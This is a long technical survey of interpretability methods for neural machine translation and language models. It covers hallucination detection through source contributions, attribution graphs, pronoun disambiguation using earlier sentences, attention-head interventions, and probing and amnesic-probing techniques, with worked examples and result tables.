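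How source contributions change from word to word may be as informative as their total. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), the distribution of source contributions stayed nearly the same throughout a hallucinated translation but shifted during a normal one. The end-of-sentence token's share of the source contribution was slightly lower in hallucinations (10.8%) than in normal translations (11.2%), so excessive use of that token doesn't seem to cause them.

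*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) reports a similar pattern in cross-attention, using nearly the same German–English data. In fully detached translations, the decoder gave its largest weight to the same source position at almost every step. A detector based on this pattern reached an AUC of 0.957 for fully detached translations, somewhat below ALTI+. It reached only 0.672 for partly detached translations and 0.508, about chance, for translations that repeat themselves. Comparing the attention with that of correct translations worked better for these two types (0.770 and 0.790).

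On news summaries, the original attention detector was barely better than chance, with balanced accuracies of 57.2% and 57.6% on two datasets. A model trained to check summaries scored 69.9% and 74.3%. Onyshchuk and colleagues explain that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misrepresent them. Similarly, a high source share is evidence that the model used the source, but not that it used it correctly.

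### Decoder-only translators

Besides the source sentence, a decoder-only translator's prompt usually contains other text, such as instructions or several example translations. A low share for the source therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies mostly on the text it has already generated.

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI to Llama 2 and to Tower, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translations and other text. Both models had 7 billion parameters, and each prompt contained five examples. In Tower, the source contributed more than any single example throughout the translation, and the prefix's share grew as the translation got longer. The source's share was also higher for German-to-English translation than for English-to-German.

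In models not trained on translation pairs, the first example contributed more than the other four in over 95% of cases. This could be partly an artefact, since multiplying shares across a decoder's layers gives early tokens higher scores. Zaranis and colleagues tested for this by placing an instruction before the examples, and its measured contribution was very small even though it came first. But they added up the scores of all the tokens in each part of the prompt, so a one-line instruction would get a low total even if each of its tokens scored fairly high.

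They also tested whether a low source share predicts full hallucination. The AUC was 97.3 for Tower from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian, but only 52.3 for Llama 2 from English to Russian. Tower's hallucinations usually copied one of the example translations, which lowers the source share, while Llama 2's usually didn't.

Errors from more recent models may be even harder to catch this way. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied the output of language models at a commercial translation company. The models sometimes added a fluent phrase only a couple of words long. One Dutch translation, for instance, attributed a nuclear programme to North Korea where the source sentence had only "its". Such an addition would hardly change an average over the whole translation, and the company's checking system also has no access to the translation model's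 attention weights. Vasileva and Sim instead use a separate word aligner and look for two or three consecutive words that match nothing in the source. They ignore single unmatched words to limit false alarms.

*Translation Heads* (2026) suggests another reason to be careful with a single source share. It found that small groups of attention heads control different parts of the task. When the researchers switched off 1% of the heads, selecting ones that determine the output language, the models could no longer write in the target language. Switching off heads that handle the translation itself reduced quality more gradually. A model could therefore take the correct language from its prompt but lose the meaning of the source, and a single total for the prompt would combine its influence on language with its influence on meaning.

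Ablation can measure dependence on the source more directly. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) blocks attention in the middle eight layers from the positions that predict target sentences 4–8 to the matching source sentences. It measures how much worse the predictions get, then subtracts the effect of the same blocking with an unrelated source, so that general damage doesn't count as use of the source. The earlier target sentences and the preceding words stay visible, though, and they already contain information from the source.

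### Indirect influence and attribution graphs

When a model translating into German renders "the car" as "der Wagen" and later uses "Wagen" to choose the pronoun "er", the English word influences the pronoun indirectly, through the noun. ALTI+ and relevance propagation count "Wagen" as part of the prefix, so they don't count this influence as coming from the source.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to include it. CAGE starts with any attribution method that scores both the prompt and the earlier output. For each output token or sentence, it sets the negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. These shares form a matrix *A*, in which each row describes one piece of output. The total influence is

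$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where *A* covers direct influence, *A*² covers influence through one intermediate piece of output, and so on. The sum ends after a limited number of terms because influence runs only from earlier text to later text.

Suppose the direct shares are as follows:

| Output | From "car" | From "it" | From "Wagen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wagen" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
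| "er" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Including the route through "Wagen", "car" contributes 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 to "er", and "it" contributes 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. The direct shares from the source alone make "it" seem twice as important as "car".

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on tasks that required several steps, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. One task consisted of arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the attribution methods had to explain the final sentence. Coverage is the proportion of relevant prompt sentences whose score was within 50% of an equal share. The deletion score is the average probability of the original output as the researchers removed prompt sentences, starting with the highest-ranked, so lower is better. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

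| Underlying method | Coverage, direct only | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion, direct only | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.429 | 0.409 |
| Removal, change in all token probabilities | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.238 | 0.222 |
| Replacement with plausible text | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.277 | 0.218 |
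| Removal, change in the output's probability | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.285 | 0.221 |

Across all four models, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and up to 134%. Coverage assumes that a model should use every relevant sentence about equally, so it is partly a test of plausibility. The deletion results are better evidence of faithfulness, and there CAGE had the lower, better score in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on the word problems and 11% on the other two tasks, although some differences were as small as 0.001.

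Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it can't indicate that a sentence made an answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend this by showing that without this constraint and the requirement that shares add up to 1, scores can grow enormously or change sign as they pass through the graph. They also report that relaxing the constraints consistently makes the results worse. Their results clearly support this when the underlying method removes sentences, but with attention times integrated gradients, dropping the requirement that shares add up to 1 slightly improved the deletion score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.351 to 0.346.

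CAGE also credits the source for choices that the source didn't determine. The model could have translated "car" as "Auto" instead of "Wagen", but CAGE passes all of the influence of "Wagen" on the pronoun back to "car" and "it". It always traces 100% of the influence back to the prompt, because every chain of output starts there. Even if only 5% of the direct influence on each word of a hallucinated translation came from the source, CAGE would assign all the credit to the prompt. To detect hallucinations, we would need the direct shares from before CAGE traces influence back through the generated words.

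## Translation that needs earlier sentences

A translator can't choose the right translation for some words without reading an earlier sentence. The best-known example is "it", whose German translation depends on a noun that may be several sentences back. Formality also matters, because Russian has different forms of "you" for a friend and a stranger, and a nearby "sir" or "honey" may be the only clue to which one fits. Ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can supply, causes problems too. English speakers can answer "Who saw the bat?" with "I did", but Russian has no matching auxiliary verb, so the translation usually has to repeat "saw". Russian past-tense verbs also show the subject's gender, so the translator has to know whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

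Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, measured how much earlier sentences help people. They hired 20 professional translators to choose between two French versions of an English sentence that differed in one ambiguous word, and varied how much of the preceding text the translators could see:

| Preceding text shown | Correct pronoun | Correct word sense |
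|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 88.7% |
| One English sentence | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| One French sentence | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| One of each | 93.6% | 87.1% |
| Five of each | 95.9% | 88.7% |

Preceding sentences helped a lot with translating pronouns but not with translating words that have several meanings, probably because the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear. Some of the examples with such words came with the wrong preceding sentences, which may have hidden a small benefit.

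Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Need Context?*, looked for context-dependent words in ordinary human translations. They counted how many words of the translation an automatic word aligner linked to each source word. When they added the previous sentence to the source, the count for pronouns fell by 12–13% between German and English, more than for other function words. But adding an unrelated sentence also lowered the pronoun count by 7–9%, so over half of the effect may come from spurious links to any added text.

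### Contrastive test sets

Pronoun errors hardly change a BLEU score, because each one affects only a word or two. The best context-aware model that Müller and colleagues tested chose the right pronoun 16 percentage points more often than a model without context, but its BLEU scores on news were only 0.4 to 1.2 points higher.

The contrastive test set now known as ContraPro measures pronoun choice. The model receives the source sentence, the preceding text and three finished translations that differ only in gender, and calculates the probability of each instead of producing its own translation. For the sentence about the bat, the translations begin with "Sie", "Er" and "Es", and the model passes if "Sie" is the most probable. ContraPro has 4,000 cases for each pronoun, taken from subtitles. In 80% of them, the antecedent (the noun that the pronoun refers to) is in an earlier sentence. Other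 researchers have built similar sets for French pronouns and for ellipsis in Russian.

A pass shows only that the model ranks the correct translation above the two wrong ones. When translating freely, it might produce none of the three. The test also supplies human German translations of the preceding sentences, whereas in ordinary use the model would have to rely on its own.

Dhankhar, Gain and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation*, showed that pronoun choice indicates little about the quality of the rest of a translation. They had a model produce several German translations of each sentence and trained it on the one whose pronoun scored best. The model learned to assign very high probability to the right pronouns, but its BLEU score fell from 25.6 to 0.07. When they also rewarded overall quality, the score rose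 to 27.0.

### Right answers without the right cue

In 2018, Müller and colleagues' transformer without context chose correctly in 47% of ContraPro cases, compared with 33% for guessing. It was right in 81% of the cases that called for "es", but in only 38% for "sie" and 22% for "er". Most of its success came from preferring "es", the most common translation. It did much better when the antecedent was more than three sentences back (65%) than when it was in the previous sentence (38%), because three-quarters of those distant cases call for "es".

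This pattern makes the results easy to misread. In *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023), the best models also scored 47%, even with access to the previous two sentences. The paper takes one model's results on distant antecedents as evidence that the model had learned long-range connections, but a stronger preference for "es" could produce the same results.

A model that uses context to translate a pronoun may not use the noun the pronoun refers to. In one ContraPro case, someone asks about a door, the next line is "It won't open", and the model has to translate "Is it locked?" A model given only one previous sentence doesn't receive the word "door" or its feminine translation, "Tür". But the German for "It won't open" begins with "Sie", so the model can repeat that pronoun. The pronoun is a legitimate clue, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model connected "it" with a door.

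Texts often contain several clues like this, and different models favour different ones. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) had models predict the last pronoun in biographies with two to six gendered words, such as "actress" and "she". BERT relied mostly on the first clue and GPT-2 on the last. Value Zeroing showed this, and so did replacing a clue's value vectors with those from a version of the text with the opposite gender. Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

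One way to test whether a model uses the preceding sentence is to change that sentence and check whether the model's choice of pronoun changes with it. A small English–French test set from 2018, which *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes, supplies four French translations of each preceding sentence. The antecedent is masculine in two and feminine in the other two, and the correct pronoun in the next sentence changes to match. A model that ignores the preceding French sentence gives the same answer all four times, so it gets exactly half right.

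### Attention and antecedents

Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, investigated whether a translation model learns to connect pronouns with their antecedents. They trained an English–Russian transformer on 2 million pairs of subtitles and gave it a second encoder for the previous English sentence. In the last layer of the main encoder, a gate *g*, with values between 0 and 1, mixes ordinary self-attention with attention to the previous sentence:

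$$c_i = g_i \odot c_i^{\text{self}} + (1 - g_i) \odot c_i^{\text{context}}$$

All information from the previous sentence has to pass through this one attention layer, so no other route can escape the analysis.

Adding the previous sentence as context raised the BLEU score from 29.5 to 30.1, while using a random sentence instead gave 29.7. When "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence, the gain was 4.8 points if the Russian pronoun was feminine and 4.3 if it was plural. The gain was only 0.3 if the pronoun was masculine, because the model without context already tended to choose the masculine.

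They then asked people to mark the antecedent of "it" in cases where the previous sentence had more than one noun. The word that received the most attention, excluding markers and punctuation, was part of the antecedent 72% of the time. A program designed for this task found the antecedent 77% of the time, and always picking the last noun worked 54% of the time.

This was an impressive result for a model trained only on translations, but it doesn't prove that the translation depended on the attention. Some of the paper's other results suggest that attention to context can be high even where context doesn't improve the translation. "I" was among the words that attended most to the previous sentence, yet where "I" referred back to something in that sentence, context didn't improve the translations (30.1 BLEU without it and 30.0 with it). Short sentences also attended more to context than long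 ones without benefiting more.

### Training attention towards useful words

Yin and colleagues also asked their translators to highlight the words that helped them choose, and collected about 14,000 annotated examples for French pronouns. The translators highlighted the antecedent about three times as often in the French text as in the English, presumably because its gender is visible only in French.

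In a transformer with access to five previous sentences in each language, the best encoder head put 61% of the attention from the pronoun on highlighted English words. In the decoder's self-attention, which covers the French text, the best head put only 10% on highlighted words. Equal attention to every word would give 4%.

Yin and colleagues then trained models to attend to the highlighted words by adding a penalty to the training loss:

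$$\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{model}})$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{human}}$ divides the attention equally among the highlighted words and $\alpha_{\text{model}}$ is the model's attention. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. To find out which words the models relied on, the researchers hid parts of the context and measured how often the models preferred the right pronoun. The second model in the table first learned to translate and then trained with the penalty.

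| Context words hidden | Ordinary model | Model trained on highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Highlighted words | 75.1% | 55.0% |
| A random 10% | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| All | 65.3% | 68.7% |

For the ordinary model, hiding the highlighted words did about as much damage as hiding random ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the relevant context. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because 10% of ten sentences is probably more words than a translator would highlight, so each highlighted word may have mattered more than average.

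The effect of the training is much clearer. Hiding the highlighted words lowered the second model's accuracy by almost 32 points, to below its accuracy with no context, so the remaining words must have made its predictions worse. This is better evidence than the attention weights because it comes from ablation. The training also lowered overall translation quality from 33.5 to 32.3 BLEU. Another model, trained with the penalty from the start, reached 33.9 BLEU but depended less on the highlighted words.

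### PECoRe: finding the word and its cue

In all these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which word depended on context. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance) to find such words in any translation and trace each one back to its cue.

The first step looks for output tokens whose prediction shifts when context is added. The model translates a sentence with its context, then calculates the probabilities for the same translation without the context. PECoRe compares the two distributions at each token, for instance by KL divergence:

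$$D = \sum_v P_{\text{ctx}}(v)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that the sentence before "It could get tangled in your hair" is "There is a bat in the attic", and that the model assigns these probabilities to the first German word:

| Candidate | With context | Without context | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sie" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
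| "er" | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| "es" | 0.05 | 0.70 | −2.64 |

Multiplying the first column of numbers by the last and adding the products gives a divergence of about 1.2 for "sie". The divergence for "Haar" ("hair") would be close to zero, because the sentence itself contains "hair". PECoRe selects tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the sentence's average, so it would select "sie".

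The second step attributes the shift to particular context words. PECoRe takes the gradient of *D* with respect to the embedding of each context token *c*. The probabilities without context don't depend on *c*, and the probabilities with context always add up to 1, so the gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_c D = \sum_v \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}\; \nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(v)$$

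This makes the attribution contrastive, since a word gets a high score if it moves probability from "es" to "sie". If a slight change to "bat" moved 0.03 of the probability from "es" to "sie", *D* would rise by 0.03 × (1.50 + 2.64), or about 0.12. If the same change to "attic" moved 0.02 from "sie" to "er", *D* would fall by about 0.04. PECoRe would therefore rank "bat" first and return the pair "bat" and "sie". Because PECoRe uses only the size of the gradient, the scores wouldn't show that "attic" favoured a different pronoun.

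To test plausibility, Sarti and colleagues ran PECoRe on 650 English–French examples in which people had marked the context-dependent words and their cues. KL divergence was among the best ways to find the dependent words. The total share of the gradient that fell on the context did not identify them reliably. They also tried finding the cues with the single attention head that best matched the human markings, but its performance dropped more than that of the other methods when PECoRe had to find the dependent words itself.

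The models also translated some ambiguous pronouns correctly without the context. On the subtitle examples, one model got 83% of the pronouns right with context, and 25% right both with and without it. On handwritten examples, the figures were 68% and 37%.

PECoRe is perhaps most useful for errors that nobody thought to test for. In one Wikipedia passage, a crowd of market women forces a king and a woman back to Paris. The French translation of the next sentence calls the pair "elles", a pronoun used only for groups of women, and PECoRe traced the mistake to the market women. In another passage, a rugby score of 26-00 became "26:00" in translation, apparently because the previous sentence gave the time as 10:00.

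### Three senses of an attention head's function

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, tested the role of attention by changing it. They forced one head at a time to give the cue a chosen weight *C* and measured the effect on accuracy in contrastive tests. For a single cue token, this means replacing its raw score, before the softmax, with

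$$\tilde{h} = \log\Big(\frac{C}{1 - C} \sum_k e^{h_k}\Big)$$

where *k* runs over the other tokens. If their exponentials add up to 10 and *C* is 0.99, the cue's exponential has to be 990, because 990/(990 + 10) = 0.99. The other tokens share the remaining 1% in their original proportions.

In a follow-up, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), the same group distinguishes three things that people may mean by a head's function:

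| Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The head attends to the cue | High average attention weight |
| Its attention is necessary | Accuracy falls when the weight is 0.01 |
| More attention would help | Accuracy rises when the weight is 0.99 |

The 2024 experiments show that how much a head attends to a word does not always match how much that attention affects accuracy. In a small English–German model, the most important head attended to the antecedent in the German text. Accuracy on ContraPro fell by more than 10 points when this head was kept from attending to the antecedent and rose by more than 5 when it was made to attend to almost nothing else. Several other heads attended to the source pronoun, but changing their attention made no difference to accuracy. One encoder head hardly attended to the antecedent, but making it do so raised accuracy by up to 2 points.

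Testing every head in this way takes thousands of evaluation runs for a larger model, so the 2026 paper uses gradients to choose which heads to test. It calculates the gradient of a loss with respect to the attention weights themselves, instead of the input embeddings. For each example the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \max_i P(w_i) - P(c)\big)$$

where *c* is the correct word and the $w_i$ are the wrong ones. If "sie" is correct with a probability of 0.3 and "es" has 0.6, the loss is 0.3. If "sie" is already ahead, the loss is zero and the example has no effect. Averaged over the dataset, the gradient estimates how much the loss would fall if a head attended slightly more to the cue. The researchers then force the attention to 0.99 only for the top 3% of combinations of a head and a type of cue, which reduces the computation by over 96%.

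To check the ranking, they also tested all the combinations on three small language models, and a limited set on a larger one. Average precision is 1 if every combination that really improves accuracy comes at the top of the ranking. These are the results for ContraPro:

| Loss | EuroLLM 1.7B | EuroLLM 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the correct word | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
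| Log-probability of the correct word against the best wrong one | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.544 | 0.314 |
| The loss above | 0.536 | 0.561 | 0.584 | 0.451 |

Negative log-likelihood is almost useless here, probably because it rewards anything that makes "sie" more probable, even if the probability comes from words that were never serious alternatives. Most of the new loss's improvement comes from comparing the candidates, as in contrastive attribution. Ignoring the examples that the model already gets right adds a smaller gain. Negative log-likelihood did better on a test of ellipsis with Qwen, where it reached 0.356, compared with 0.483 for the new loss.

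Mąka and colleagues then applied the method to translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. They tested four phenomena (gender, verb ellipsis, formality and inflection) in 50 combinations of model, language and phenomenon, though they describe this as an analysis of 50 phenomena. The 18 combinations for formality and inflection gave no statistically significant improvements. The data for these two phenomena had no marked context cues, so the researchers could only vary attention to the ambiguous word itself.

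For gender and ellipsis, some heads improved accuracy for several languages, and a few helped with both. But a high average attention weight didn't reliably identify the heads that affected accuracy. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the English pronoun when the model predicted the German one. Forcing this weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99 never changed accuracy significantly. Mąka and colleagues suspect that other heads have the same effect, and point to one in the next layer with a similar attention pattern. Suppressing both heads at once would be a good test.

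Training a head to attend more to the cue can make some of the improvements permanent. EuroLLM 1.7B scored 83.1% on ContraPro with one sentence of context, and training one head raised this by 2.7 points with almost no change in BLEU. Forcing another head's attention added 3.6 points, but training that head added only 1.0.

The gradients are reliable only as averages. For individual sentences, they often changed sign as the researchers varied the attention weight, whereas the total over the dataset changed steadily. The method can therefore identify heads that generally help with pronouns, but it can't show why a model produced "sie" in a particular sentence.

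## Probing for information that is present but perhaps unused

Experiments on attention heads show which heads help a model choose "sie", but not what information the vectors contain. Researchers usually investigate that with probes, although a model may not use the information a probe can find.

### How to train a probe

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, used probes to find out what translation models learn about the structure of words. They trained LSTM encoder-decoder models to translate TED talks, froze each model, ran sentences through its encoder and saved the vector at every word. They then trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech from its vector. Probes for transformers work the same way.

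The encoder's vectors predicted parts of speech better than plain word vectors, as expected, since the encoder adds context. But the first encoder layer predicted them better than the second, even though adding the second layer improved translation (by 1.11 BLEU in one Arabic–Hebrew model). Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers represent the structure of words, while higher ones represent more about meaning. The second layer may also hold the same information in a form that is harder for the probe to extract.

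They also trained a model to reproduce Arabic sentences instead of translating them. It did this almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for predicting parts of speech than the translation models' vectors. So a model's success at its own task is a poor guide to what a probe will find.

If a probe does much better than always guessing the most common label, a classifier of that kind can recover the property from those vectors, but this doesn't show that the model uses the property. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a different classifier might find it.

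### A probe for the gender of "it"

For the pronoun example, we could collect English sentences containing "it", label each with the gender of the antecedent's German translation, and train a probe on the encoder's vector at "it". On ContraPro, guessing the gender would be right a third of the time.

If the probe is right 90% of the time, the encoder may have marked "it" as feminine, or the vector may contain only a trace of the word "bat" and the probe may have learned from its training labels that bats are feminine in German. Testing the probe on nouns absent from its training would help to separate these cases, since it could then succeed only if the vectors for feminine nouns had something in common. The common feature might still be meaning rather than gender, because many abstract nouns are feminine in German.

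The labels are also a problem, because "car" can be translated as the neuter "das Auto" or the masculine "der Wagen", and you can't tell from the encoder's vector which one the decoder will produce. For such nouns, it would be better to probe the decoder after it has produced the noun.

Even if a probe were perfectly accurate, the model could still produce the wrong pronoun. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports a similar problem in speech translation, where models had to use grammatical forms that matched the speaker's gender. In the encoder-decoder model, a probe identified the gender more accurately than the translations expressed it, so some translations were wrong even though the vectors contained the right gender. The paper suggests that biases in the language sometimes override the information about gender in the speaker's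 voice.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test for whether a probe memorises. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. If the labels are parts of speech, "bat" might always be labelled an adverb. Because the labels are random, a language model won't have learned to represent them, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

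They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real labels but memorised far more. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such networks, didn't reliably help. Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe predict the word's part of speech.

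*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the random labels in control tasks are unlike language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Under that assumption, its own probe, which reached 74.5% on random labels, would be the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. This second objection seems right, because a probe can memorise a label for "bat" only if the vector reveals that the word is "bat".

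Selectivity would be especially hard to interpret for the pronoun probe. The gender of many German nouns is close to arbitrary, so the real task already resembles a control task. A probe could do well on both by memorising the label for each noun, so low selectivity would not settle whether the representations encode gender.

The control probe also has to have access to any shortcut that the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from a vector's position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an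 average of 0.284 AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

We also can't tell which property takes up more of a vector by comparing two probes' accuracies. In a speech model, one probe identified speakers with 94.5% balanced accuracy and another identified speech sounds with 70.3%, but the tasks differ in difficulty. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) therefore tries to reconstruct the vectors from the properties instead.

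### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. If Alice and Bob both have the vectors but only Alice has the labels, the description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to know all the labels. When a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions require few bits.

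Bob also needs the probe. One solution, the variational code, adds the cost of sending the probe's weights. The other, the online code, sends the labels in blocks, and both sides train the same probe on the blocks sent so far:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here *K* is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of examples in the first block, and *B* is the number of blocks. The probe $q_b$ is trained on all the blocks before block *b*, and $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability it gives to $y_j$, the correct label of the vector $x_j$. The first block has the same code length as random guessing because no probe has been trained yet.

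Suppose we have 1,000 vectors for "it", each labeled with one of three genders, so encoding a label by guessing takes 1.58 bits. A probe trained on these vectors needs 100 examples before it gives the right gender a probability of 0.9, after which each label takes 0.15 bits. The total is about 158 + 137 = 295 bits. If a probe on another set of vectors needs 500 examples to predict equally well, the total is about 792 + 76 = 868 bits. Both probes could reach the same final accuracy, but the gender is much easier to find in the first set.

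Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a larger probe that had two hidden layers. The code lengths below are in thousands of bits and come from the variational code:

| Vectors | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
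| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In the first row, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, but encoding them still takes more bits. In the second row, accuracy differs by less than 6 points, while the code length differs more than fivefold. The online code gave similar results. Accuracy also depended heavily on probe size, whereas description length led to the same conclusions in all ten settings tested.

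Description length is a better measure of how accessible a property is, but easily accessible information can still go unused.

### Removing a property from the vectors

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test whether BERT relies on a property encoded in its vectors. They removed the property and measured how well BERT could still predict words. If the predictions stay the same, the model probably doesn't rely on that property after the point where it was removed.

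To remove a property, they train a linear probe and find the direction *w* along which it separates the labels. They then delete that direction from every vector:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes a property that a linear probe can detect by deleting the part of each vector that lies along the probe's weight vector, *w*. For example, if a probe detects feminine antecedents from the first entry of a two-entry vector alone, *w* is (1, 0), and (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). A new probe may find the property in another direction, so INLP repeats the training and deletion until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

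Deleting directions can damage a model regardless of what information they contain, so the experiment included a control that deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
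|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes' accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), and Elazar and colleagues conclude that good probing results don't indicate importance. But that correlation depends on comparing raw accuracies, and the probe for names has the highest accuracy mainly because 86% of words have the same label. If we rank the probes by how far they beat the most common label, the rank correlation with the fall in correct words is 0.77, although six properties are too few to establish either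 figure.

The phrase boundaries are much better evidence that information can be present but unused. Probes found them far more often than chance would predict, but removing them did not hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may have used them in earlier layers, since removing them from some middle layers did affect its predictions when the word was masked.

In the experiments in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, BERT predicted 57.0% of words correctly. Removing information about the broad part of speech lowered this to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most for function words, and in one sentence BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

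### Removing less of everything else

BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes only one direction per label, which is the average vector for that label minus the average for all other labels. For the pronoun, the direction for "feminine" would be the average vector at "it" when the antecedent is feminine minus the average when the antecedent has any other gender. LEACE is a similar method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use.

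These are the percentages of words that BERT still predicted correctly, from the same starting point of 94%:

| Removal | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Equally many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Equally many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
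| Equally many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

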